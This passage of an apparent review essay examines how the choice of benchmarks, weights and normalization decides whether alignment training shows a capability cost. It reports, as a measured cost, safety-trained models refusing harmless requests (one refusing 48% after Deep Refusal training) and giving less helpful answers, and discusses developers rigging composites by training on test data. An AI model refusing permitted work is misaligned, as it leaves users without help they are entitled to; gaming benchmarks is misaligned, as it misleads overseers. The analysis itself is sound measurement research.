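Every summary shows an overall loss. Chance correction makes it larger because it doubles the losses on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense. In the first version, most of the loss comes from PIQA and a set of easy science questions, which fell by 11 points each. No score rose in that version, so no choice of weights could produce a gain. In the other two versions, school arithmetic (GSM8K) rose by 2 points in one and 1 point in the other, but it would need a weight of about 60% or 70% to cancel the losses elsewhere.

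The ranking of the two later versions is much less certain. Adding the documents at the very end scores higher on the mean but lower on the geometric mean. The reversal comes from PopQA, a test of obscure facts, where one version scored 11 and the other 10. In the geometric mean, that one-point difference counts as a 9% loss.

Tice and colleagues describe MMLU scores as largely unchanged, although they fell from 53 to 47 in both of the later versions. They trained each version only once, because pretraining is expensive, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary from run to run. That variation may not be negligible. Another of their models, trained without most of the usual discussion of AI, lost 5 points on CUTE, a test of handling individual letters in words, and there is no obvious reason why removing that discussion would lower the score.

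### An experiment in which every score rose

The strongest evidence for a gain comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with realistic conversations and rewarded the model for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They trained the comparison model on standard data alone, using the same amount of compute. The score changes are therefore differences between these two models, not between one model before and after training.

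| Test | Standard training | With 5% alignment data | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 | 2.2 to 7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 | −1.1 to 10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 | 4.8 to 9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 | −3.5 to 5.9 |

All four scores rose, so no weighted average of them with positive weights shows an alignment tax. The composite gain is between 1.2 and 7.1 points, depending on the weights, and about 4.5 with equal weights. The intervals for mathematics and instruction following include zero, so those gains could be due to chance. The other two gains are hard to dismiss as sampling error. However, intervals like these usually reflect only the choice of questions, and a second pair of training runs might differ by more.

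The result holds for any weights on these four tests, but a fifth test could still show a loss. The same model refused requests in everyday conversations 2.7% of the time, versus 1.5% for the comparison model. Whether the refusal rate belongs in the composite depends on how one defines capability.

### What counts as capability

Researchers don't agree on which tests measure capability and which measure alignment. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. Bai and colleagues used it as a test of alignment, while Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, used it as one of five tests of general usefulness.

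Dashtbani and Dmitrienko wanted safe behavior to depend on more of the network. They fine-tuned four small chat models with DPO while gradually switching off the neurons that mattered most for refusals, so that other parts had to take over. They also measured how often the models refused harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as one containing the word "kill". They did not average these results, but the averages depend heavily on which results one includes. In the table, the core tests are ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande, MMLU and HellaSwag, and "answering" is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

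| Model | Four core tests | Core and TruthfulQA | Core and answering | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −1.4 | +0.7 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.3 | +3.1 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.9 | +2.0 | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 | +2.1 |

Three of the four models show a small alignment tax on the core tests, but all four show a gain when TruthfulQA is added to the average. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points, much more than any other score changed. TruthfulQA makes up 20% of the equally weighted five-test average, but a weight of 13% would be enough to remove the tax from all the models.

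Honesty is one of the aims of alignment training, so including TruthfulQA in the average lets part of the training's benefit offset its cost, as HHH does in Sun and colleagues' composite. A measure of alignment costs should therefore exclude TruthfulQA. An assessment of whether the trained model is better overall should include it, along with the safety results, because users get better answers from a model that stops repeating popular myths.

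Instruction following raises the same problem. Askell and colleagues define a helpful system partly as one that attempts the task it is given, so a test of instruction following measures one of the aims of the training. Tice and colleagues and Jagadeesh and colleagues nevertheless count it as a capability. This choice doesn't change their conclusions, because the instruction-following score in *Alignment Pretraining* moved by at most a point, and leaving the test out of the OpenAI experiment would raise the average gain from about 4.5 to 5.5 points. The choice would matter much more in a comparison with a raw model that has never learned to follow instructions, because the aligned model would gain a lot almost by definition.

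A single score for instruction following can also hide a loss. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports results on MT-Bench, which rates a model's first and second replies in a conversation on a ten-point scale. At the strongest alignment setting, the first-reply rating rose from 7.60 to 8.51, but the second-reply rating fell from 7.20 to 7.06. The average of the two rose by about 0.4, so a reader who saw only the average would miss the decline in the second reply.

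Refusing harmless requests is a cost that ordinary benchmarks barely measure, because exam questions rarely sound dangerous. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's comparison with an earlier method called Deep Refusal, Llama-3-8B refused 48% of the harmless requests in one test after Deep Refusal training, up from 5% before, even though the training data included examples from that test. Its score on WinoGrande meanwhile rose from 64.3 to 69.4, and its score on HellaSwag from 64.9 to 72.6. An average of those two scores would show a gain of 6.4 points and would not reflect the increase in refusals.

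Whether refusals are reported in absolute or relative terms also matters. In the OpenAI experiment, the share of everyday conversations in which the model did not refuse fell from 98.5% to 97.3%. Adding this share as a fifth score with equal weight would lower the average gain only from about 4.5 to 3.3 points. But refusals increased by 80%, and that relative figure may be more meaningful to someone whose ordinary question is refused.

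Safety training can make a model's answers less helpful even when it doesn't refuse. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large open models with copies that lacked the safety training. They gave the models harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in six languages and asked another language model which answer was more helpful. On two of their three sets of prompts, the aligned models refused hardly any more often than the copies, but the judge still often preferred the copies' answers. When both models answered, the answers differed mainly in how practical and complete they were. For most of the models, the loss of helpfulness was greater in other languages than in English.

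Their measure is the share of comparisons that the copy wins. Two identical models would also win some comparisons against each other, so a positive share does not by itself show a loss. The differences between languages are easier to interpret, but a low alignment cost can mean that safety training had little effect. Yoon and colleagues found this in some languages for one model, Qwen3.

**Calibration** is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. Askell and colleagues treat this as part of honesty, which would make it an alignment property, yet alignment training can make it worse. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. The exam average does not reflect this change because it counts only whether each answer is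 right. A user who relies on the model's confidence to decide when to check its work would notice the difference.

**Diversity of answers** is also missing from nearly all of these composites. *DNAlign* (2026), a study of a safety training method, includes it through a score that falls when a model repeats phrases of two to four words. Most accuracy tests need only one answer per question, so a model can lose all its variety without scoring lower. That would be a serious loss for a novelist who wants twenty different plots but might be an improvement for a company that wants consistent replies to customers, so no single weight for diversity would suit both.

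### The case for a negative tax

Some alignment researchers argue that the best alignment methods make models more capable, so the alignment tax is negative. Their usual example is RLHF, which researchers developed partly for safety but every leading company adopted, largely because it made models more useful. Bai and colleagues similarly concluded that there was little reason to deploy large models without alignment training. If alignment methods generally made models more capable, customers would prefer aligned models, which would remove the incentive problem that worries Leike.

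Critics reply that this redefines capability. A model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so a rise in usefulness may be the same thing as the improvement in alignment. They also say that averages can mislead when a base model is erratic. Suppose it writes excellent code one time in ten and nonsense otherwise, while the aligned model writes mediocre code every time. The aligned model will have the higher average score, but alignment training may have destroyed an ability that a better prompt could have brought out.

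Bai and colleagues' own results give this objection some support, since the large models' gain disappeared once the prompt contained solved examples. The results are then evidence of no alignment tax, which is good news but a weaker claim than a gain.

Another objection is that the raw model is the wrong baseline. RLHF usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, but a developer who cared only about sales could reward helpfulness alone. Any loss from also rewarding harmlessness is the gap between those two trained models, which can't be measured by comparison with the raw model. One reason to expect a gap is that Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. However, their seven-test average compares the helpful and harmless models only with raw ones.

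In the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro test science and programming, not good behavior, so the gains on them don't simply reflect better alignment. The comparison model received the same amount of reinforcement learning, so the gains don't come from extra training either. But some other use of the 5% of the data used for alignment, such as more mathematics problems, might have raised the scores further. In that case, the alignment data would have kept scores below what the best alternative could achieve, even though every score went up.

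That experiment also doesn't show what alignment training does in general. Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 examples of refusals, and scores on a single test fell by up to 43 points. The two teams used different models, data and methods, so comparing their results can't show which of those differences mattered. But the results do show that the "alignment tax" can be a loss or a gain, so a claim about it should name the training method as well as the composite.

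## What happens when weights and benchmarks are varied systematically

Cases where two composites lead to different conclusions about an alignment tax show that the aggregation method can matter, but a single case doesn't show how often it does. To find out, some researchers have recomputed whole rankings under thousands of weightings, or with each benchmark left out in turn. The top model changed often on one large leaderboard, while the order hardly changed on other composites. But even a very stable ranking is weak evidence about an alignment tax, because the tax is a small difference between two similar models.

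### Ten thousand weightings of one leaderboard

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analyzed 4,576 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks: IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH (competition mathematics), BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories). They reranked the models under 10,000 random sets of weights. The model that leads under equal weights lost first place in 38% of these rankings, and 23 different models came first at least once.

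The 38% figure depends on how uneven the weights can be. It comes from draws in which every combination of weights was equally likely, including some that gave one benchmark most of the total. When Sha and Zhao kept the weights closer to equal, mostly between about 7% and 26% each, the leader changed in 12% of draws, compared with 63% when the weights were extremely uneven. The 23 winners are only 0.5% of the models, so the weights mostly determined which of a small group came first.

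Leaving out benchmarks also had large effects. Without MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Compared with the full ranking, the best choice of four benchmarks reversed the order of about 3% of model pairs, while the worst reversed about 12%.

Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because leaving out a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero. They also measured the two effects differently. For the choice of weights, they looked at changes in the top-ranked model, and for the choice of benchmarks, they looked mostly at changes in the order of all the models. Still, a researcher measuring an alignment tax usually picks three to eight benchmarks out of hundreds, which gives nearly all the available tests a weight of zero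 before any discussion of how to weight the rest.

### Effective dimensions and near-duplicates

The six benchmarks contain less independent information than their number suggests. Sha and Zhao measure this with effective dimensionality (ED). They first split the differences between models into principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance that component $i$ accounts for, then

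$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

ED would be 6 if six components were equally important and 1 if a single component explained all the variance. On this leaderboard, the largest component explains 75.6% of the variance. The square of that share is 0.57, so ED can't exceed 1/0.57, or about 1.75. The actual value is about 1.7.

The value of 1.7 depends on scaling, as the composites do. The basic measure subtracts each benchmark's mean but doesn't equalize the spreads. Two uncorrelated benchmarks with standard deviations of 10 and 2 points would have an ED of only 1.08, because nearly all the variance comes from one of them. A low ED can therefore mean that the benchmarks overlap or that a few of them account for most of the variance.

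The correlations show more directly that some benchmarks overlap. BBH and MMLU-Pro rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Equal weights give each of them one sixth of the composite, so what they both measure gets one third. Suppose alignment training raises a model's score by 3 points on one benchmark and lowers it by 2 on another. The equally weighted average is a gain of 0.5 points. Adding a near-copy of the second benchmark, also with a 2-point loss, changes the average to a loss of about 0.3 points.

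Alignment training may still affect scores differently on two benchmarks that rank models alike. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so nearly all benchmarks correlate across a leaderboard. Sha and Zhao found that MATH and MuSR had a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known ones. They warn that two correlated tests may measure distinct abilities that current models happen to have together. Before merging two benchmarks in a study of alignment costs, researchers would want to know whether training changes their scores in similar ways, which requires data from several training runs.

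*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) instead assigns weights using descriptions of the benchmarks. It examines how a benchmark's influence shifts when developers report only some of their scores, a common problem because developers choose what to publish.

### Nominal and effective weights

The weight in the formula is a benchmark's nominal weight. Its effective weight is how much it contributes to the differences between models. One common definition is the benchmark's share of the composite's variance:

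$$e_i = \frac{w_i\,\text{Cov}(s_i, C)}{\text{Var}(C)},$$

where $C$ is the composite. These shares add up to 1. If two uncorrelated benchmarks have equal nominal weights and standard deviations of 15 and 5 points, their effective weights are 90% and 10%.

The two kinds of weight differ noticeably in the composite score from *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), in which seven AI models ran a simulated online clothing shop, mostly for 30 days at a time. The score combines business results, reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and continuity (the share of the period during which the model kept working). The effective weights below are calculated from the models' average component scores.

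| Component | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 70% | 87% |
| Reliability | 20% | 13% |
| Continuity | 10% | 0% |

Continuity has no effective weight because all seven models scored perfectly on it, but that would change with other models. When Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained a smaller model on similar tasks, its continuity score rose from 0.52 to 0.74, which contributed about 9% of the increase in its composite.

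A benchmark's contribution to a before-and-after comparison is its nominal weight times its score change, so benchmarks with equal weights can have unequal influence. In the eight-task InstructGPT composite, DROP and RTE together have a quarter of the nominal weight, but their changes of −12.3 and +10.5 make up 62% of the total absolute change.

### Composites whose order hardly changes

Some rankings stay nearly the same under almost any reasonable change of method. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 models use software tools to answer financial questions. They averaged nine metrics, then tried leaving out one metric at a time, giving equal weight to four groups of metrics, and taking the median. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau never fell below 0.974.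 Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so a tau of 0.974 corresponds to one reversed pair.

StoreBench was nearly as stable. The top four models and the last one kept their places under all three sets of weights that Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried. Their places would be the same under any non-negative weights, because the top four models on business are also the top four on reliability, in the same order, and one model is last on both. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is better at business, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more reliable, can switch places. GPT-5.6 Sol moves ahead once reliability has slightly more than half the weight of business.

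An older statistical argument also suggests that weights rarely matter much. Wainer (1976) proved in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that, under very general conditions, replacing regression weights with equal weights loses almost no accuracy. Wainer also showed that equal weights are more robust, since weights estimated from a sample partly fit its noise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reached a similar conclusion about numerical predictions and describes how equal weights were used to help choose a bullet for the Denver police.

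The reason is easiest to see with $n$ benchmarks that have the same spread and the same correlation $r$ with one another. The correlation between the equally weighted composite and one with weights $w_i$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r + (1-r)/n}{r + (1-r)\sum w_i^2}}.$$

Suppose one of six benchmarks gets half the weight and the others get 10% each. If the correlation between benchmarks, $r$, is 0.7, the new composite correlates at 0.97 with the equally weighted one. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, that figure is only 0.75. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, pointed out that the case for equal weights rested on idealized examples like this one, and examined more complex patterns of variances.

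Sha and Zhao prove that for two benchmarks with equal spread and correlation $\rho$, no positively weighted composite can correlate above $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with both. The limit is 0.99 for BBH and MMLU-Pro. For MATH and MuSR among the 188 models, it is 0.42, so any such composite correlates weakly with at least one of them.

### Why a stable ranking doesn't settle a tax

Wainer's argument concerns scores that rise and fall together. That is often true when the models range from very weak to very strong, but a base model and its aligned version are usually close on every benchmark. What matters then is whether the score changes agree, and they can point in opposite directions even when the scores themselves correlate strongly. For example:

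| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Equal weights | Weights of 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80 | 60 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Aligned | 77 | 62 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Competitor | 65 | 48 | 56.5 | 53.1 |

The competitor is about 13 points behind under both weightings, and no choice of weights would let it catch up. But the new weights turn an alignment tax of 0.5 points into a gain of 0.5 points.

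Rank correlations barely change after such a reversal. In a table of 13 models, swapping the base and aligned models lowers Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.974, the lowest value that Cao and colleagues found. On a leaderboard with 4,576 models, the swap would affect one of about 10.5 million pairs. A paper could therefore report a nearly perfect rank correlation between two methods that lead to opposite conclusions about whether alignment training has a cost.

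The size of the differences between models can also change even when their order doesn't. Six of the nine FinTrace metrics are ratings from 1 to 5, and the published averages are consistent with dividing these ratings by 5, which makes the worst possible rating count as 0.2. Rescaling the ratings so that the worst counts as 0 leaves all 13 models in the same order but widens the gap between first and last from 0.38 to 0.45, or by about a fifth. An alignment tax measured on this scale could grow or shrink in the same way.

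### The range rule

For weighted arithmetic means, there is a simple way to find out whether the weights can change the sign of a tax. Let $d_i$ be the score change on benchmark $i$. The change in the composite is the weighted mean of these changes, and with non-negative weights that add up to 1,

$$d_{\min} = \sum_i w_i d_{\min} \le \sum_i w_i d_i \le \sum_i w_i d_{\max} = d_{\max}.$$

Depending on the weights, the change in a weighted-average composite can take any value from the worst single-benchmark change to the best. Putting all the weight on the benchmark with the worst or best change gives the two extremes, and splitting it between those two benchmarks gives every value in between. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the composite shows an alignment tax or a gain, unless all the benchmarks change in the same direction.

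When all benchmark scores change in the same direction, the overall score also changes in that direction under many aggregation choices. Chance correction multiplies each change by a positive number, so it can't reverse its direction. The geometric mean increases with every score, so it falls if every score falls.

Most people would reject a composite that puts all its weight on one test, so it helps to also try milder limits. In the table, each weight can range from half to double its equal share. The last column gives the share of all possible weightings that show a tax, counting each weighting equally. The InstructGPT results are zero-shot, and SafeChain is the long chain-of-thought dataset that Huang and colleagues used for safety training.

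| Result | Equal weights | Any weights | Half to double the equal share | Weightings with a tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (PPO-ptx), raw | −1.2 | −12.3 to +10.5 | −4.4 to +1.9 | 75% |
| InstructGPT (PPO-ptx), chance-corrected | +0.1 | −12.3 to +21.0 | −3.7 to +4.7 | 55% |
| Plain PPO, raw | −6.4 | −20.6 to +14.1 | −11.6 to −0.6 | 96% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | −7.1 | −10.0 to −4.2 | −8.5 to −5.6 | 100% |

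The last column doesn't need a simulation. If all the changes differ, the share of weightings with a gain is

$$\sum_{i:\,d_i>0}\ \prod_{j \ne i} \frac{d_i}{d_i - d_j}.$$

With one gain of $a$ points and one loss of $b$, this is just $a/(a+b)$.

The result for the finished InstructGPT model is fragile. Raising RTE's weight from 12.5% to 22%, with the other tasks sharing the rest equally, removes the raw tax. Plain PPO also fails the strict test, because its RTE score rose by 14.1 points, but its tax persists as long as every task's weight stays between half and double the equal share.

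These percentages depend on which weightings one considers, and they are not probabilities that a tax exists. For the finished InstructGPT, weights mostly between 5% and 20% would give a tax on raw scores more than 95% of the time, but only about half the time after chance correction. If researchers agree that the weights should be roughly equal, the choice of normalization matters more here than the exact weights.

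The rule also treats the score changes as exact. All three scores fall after SafeChain, but only the loss on MATH500 exceeds its 95% margin of error (4.2 ± 3.8 points, without allowing for pairing). The other two could be due to chance. After DirectRefusal, the dataset of short refusals, all three losses exceed their margins. Each is also larger than the corresponding loss after SafeChain, so no choice of weights could make SafeChain's overall loss the larger one.

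### Sensitivity analysis for composite indicators

Statisticians who rank countries have standard methods for this problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends examining the correlations between indicators before choosing weights. It also suggests testing how normalization affects the outcome. Min-max normalization, for example, can increase the influence of an indicator whose values lie close together, as benchmark scores often do when the models are similar.

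Uncertainty analysis recomputes the index under many plausible combinations of methods and reports how much the results vary. Sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the variation. In its handbook, the Joint Research Centre (2005) recommended both and warned that presenting the same composite differently can change the message policymakers take from it. Its *COIN Tool* later put many of the handbook's recommendations into software.

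Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, describe an audit with an adapted version of that tool. Their index ranks 135 countries on how well they govern AI, using data on policies, civil society and general conditions such as the rule of law. The audit produced 48 rankings:

- Seven normalization methods, three sets of weights and two kinds of mean give 42 combinations.
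- Five more rankings use only ranks or pairwise comparisons, including the Borda and Copeland rules.
- The last one leaves missing data unfilled and serves only as a comparison.

Norway came first in all the rankings used for the published intervals. South Africa officially ranked 77th, but its interval ran from 48 to 79, so at least one alternative method placed it 29 places higher. When the audit used only linear normalization, about a third of the countries moved by five places or fewer, and about two thirds by ten or fewer.

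Changing the normalization affected the ranks least, and switching to the geometric mean affected them most, particularly when combined with equal weights. The official weights are 60% for policy, 30% for general conditions and 10% for civil society, so equal weights are a big change. The geometric mean is sensitive because many countries score zero on some indicators. The audit added 50 to each of the three main scores before taking the geometric mean and subtracted 50 afterwards, which reduces the effect of low scores but doesn't remove it.

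Leaving out any single indicator changed the ranking little. Removing the most influential one, the share of low-carbon energy, moved countries by a combined 34 places, an average of about a quarter of a place each. An index with more than 30 indicators naturally depends less on any one of them than a composite of six benchmarks does.

The published intervals show less variation than the full audit found because they cover only the 15 rankings that combine linear normalization with arithmetic means, and they leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues explain that these methods fit the structure of the index and are easier to interpret. That is reasonable, but the restriction excludes the geometric mean, which changed the ranks most. Readers need to know which methods a robustness test excluded and why, since the exclusions can make its results look reassuring.

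There doesn't seem to be any published study that recomputes an alignment tax under many aggregation rules in this way.

### Gaming the composite

A developer who knows the formula can also try to influence the result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats training on test data as election bribery, in which each task is a voter and training on that task bribes the voter to rank a favored model first. The study calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place, using data from 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BBH. The table gives the share of tasks needed for the median model.

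| Rule | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28% | 54% |
| Median | 40% | 50% |
| Majority comparison | 51% | 50% |
| Win rate | 78% | 92% |

The mean is relatively easy to manipulate because a big gain on one task can make up for small deficits on many others. The best strategy is to train on the tasks where the model has the most room to improve until the total gain covers the gap. With win rates, even a perfect score on a task gives the model at most one win against each competitor, so the developer has to cheat on many tasks.

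These figures assume that cheating always produces a perfect score and never harms performance elsewhere, so real manipulation would be harder. HELM's developers nevertheless switched from win rates to mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which other models are included and are sensitive to small score differences.

That sensitivity makes ordinal rules easier to game when only two models are compared. The finished InstructGPT gained on three tasks and lost on five. Raising its scores on WSC and QuAC by about one point each would give it five gains and three losses, making it better overall by majority comparison. Removing the tax from the raw mean would require raising scores by a total of about 10 points, spread over any of the tasks. The study's ranking of rules therefore may not hold for alignment taxes.

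Researchers have documented that some leading models were trained on test data, but the extent is hard to check because most of their developers keep the training data secret. This evidence concerns leaderboards and doesn't show that anyone has deliberately hidden an alignment tax.

Composites can distort research without any cheating. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models developers who invest wherever the benchmark rewards them, and argues that a single index predictably shifts effort toward what it measures. It derives the best weights for a benchmark designer to choose:

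$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M w.$$

Here $w$ is the real value of each skill, $M$ reflects how easily developers can improve each one, $\Sigma$ is the measurement noise and $r$ is how much developers dislike the resulting risk. If the skills are separate and the noise is independent, each weight becomes $w_i m_i/(m_i + r\sigma_i^2)$, so a noisy benchmark should get less weight than the real value of its skill. By this reasoning, WSC, with 104 questions, should count less than an equally important test with 10,000.

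### A procedure for reporting a tax

The range rule and the practice of country rankings suggest a fairly simple way to report an alignment tax:

1. **Choose the benchmarks, metrics and weights before seeing the results, and explain the weights.** Data on what people use the model for would be the best basis. Tests of alignment itself belong in a separate table. Tests that resemble the training data need a warning, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* marks them and excludes them when comparing models trained on different subjects.
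2. **Publish every score change with a margin of error.** The margin should use the paired formula. Repeated training runs would show how much the changes vary for reasons other than the choice of questions.
3. **State the worst and best changes.** If they have the same sign and every change exceeds its margin, the direction of the result doesn't depend on the weights.
4. **If the signs differ, recompute the composite under a short list of methods chosen in advance.** The list could include raw and chance-corrected means, weights between half and double the equal share, and versions that leave out one benchmark at a time. The lowest and highest results then belong next to the headline figure.
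5. **Say which choice decides the sign.** For the finished InstructGPT, that would be the weights of DROP and RTE and whether to correct for chance.

The list of methods is itself open to abuse. Including min-max normalization with only two models makes almost any result look uncertain, and leaving out an inconvenient method can make a fragile result look solid. Each method therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the result. For example, the arithmetic mean is suitable when the number of failed requests matters.

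Steps 3 to 5 need no new experiments, so readers can do them if the scores are public. Results for individual questions are more useful than totals because they allow paired margins of error.

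## Whether a composite score measures one capability

If the benchmarks all measure one underlying ability, their weights mainly affect how precisely the average estimates it, but if they measure separate things, the weights determine what the average means. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities with tests, has a model for each case. Language models' benchmark scores share a large general factor, but the evidence for it comes from comparing different models, whereas an alignment tax is a change within one model.

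### Two readings of an average

In a reflective model, an unobserved ability causes the scores. The score on benchmark $i$ is

$$y_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the ability, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the benchmark responds to it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the score. In a formative model, the scores define the index:

$$C = \sum_i w_i y_i.$$

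The Human Development Index is formative. The UN decided that long life, schooling and income together constitute development, so they are not symptoms of a hidden quantity. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls this approach "measurement by fiat".

The two models have different implications for an alignment tax:

| | Reflective | Formative |
|---|---|---|
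| Weights | Affect precision, and the best ones favor benchmarks that track the ability closely with little noise | Define the composite, so they need a justification from outside the data |
| Leaving out a benchmark | Makes the estimate noisier | Changes what the composite measures |
| Benchmarks that disagree | Suggest noise or a second ability | Are no problem |
| An alignment tax | A fall in the ability, which should lower every score | A fall in the weighted total, which one benchmark can cause alone |

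Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns against using correlations to choose between the models. Tests can correlate because they share a method or format, and the components of a sensible index can barely correlate.

The choice between a reflective and a formative model also affects the margin of error. Under the reflective model, the eight InstructGPT tasks are a sample of the many tests that could have measured the same ability. Their zero-shot score changes have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the mean change of −1.2 has a 95% margin of about ±5.5 points if the tasks are a random sample with equal loadings. Under the formative model, the eight tasks define what the composite measures, so the margin depends only on the noise within each test. The two smallest tests contribute a margin of about ±1.8 points.

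Some methodologists reject formative measurement altogether. According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors in that debate now consider formative measurement irrelevant. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to discover a hidden trait, but it matters less to a developer who wants to know what share of users' requests a model will get right, because that share is well defined whether or not a single ability accounts for it.

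### Evidence for a general factor

Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) summarizes two early studies that applied it to language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models and found three factors, which they labeled comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted poorly, probably because the sample was small. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, along with a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

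Larger and newer datasets also show a dominant factor. Kearns analyzed 4,395 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard on 19 of BBH's reasoning tasks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 configurations of recent models with scores on all 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
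|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the factors explain |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of the variance that the factors explain |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |

A general factor in benchmark scores need not reflect a general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical pattern of scores rising together from a single capacity that causes the pattern. Scores would also rise together if each test drew on many small, overlapping skills, or if newer models were better at everything.

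Model size and release date explain part of the factor. Kearns found that the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for model size. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date lowered the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points.

The factor also depends on how scores are normalized. When Kearns used a model that lets size influence the abilities directly, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor was mostly a proxy for size. But the new model also replaced the raw scores with the log-odds of chance-corrected scores, and with this rescaling alone the shares were almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling therefore seems to have split the factor. In Zhu's data, log-odds had the opposite effect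 and raised the largest factor's share to 91.8%.

Krakauer reports that the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released after September 2024. The later group contains only four models, far too few to establish a trend. With four models, three components always explain all the variance, so the largest must explain at least a third even if the scores are unrelated.

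Some structure remains beyond the general factor. Zhu tested whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something separate, and found that they did not form their own factor. But when Zhu hid each of these benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than a simple average, explaining 81% of the variance compared with 77%. This advantage appeared with linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall.

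None of these studies shows that alignment training raises or lowers all abilities together, since scores that correlate across models can still change in opposite directions during training. Testing for a general factor in alignment taxes would require a factor analysis of the score changes from many training runs.

Calling the factor "capability" also requires evidence. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that such a term gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations, for example with other tests and outcomes outside the tests. Few benchmarks come with much evidence of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used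 uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Safety scores that track capability

The general factor also complicates the measurement of safety, the other side of the trade-off. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed a general capability score for dozens of models from ordinary benchmarks and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores, including those on TruthfulQA, had a strong positive correlation with capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. Other safety measures worsened as capability rose, for example because more capable models know more about dangerous subjects.

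If a safety score mostly tracks capability, a method that only makes a model more capable can appear to make it safer with no loss of capability. Comparing a model with its base version helps because both start from the same capability, but training that raises capability could still raise the safety score.

However, a correlation across models isn't enough to determine how to classify a test. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's experiment, TruthfulQA scores rose far more than core capability scores, so general capability can't explain those gains.

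### Item response theory

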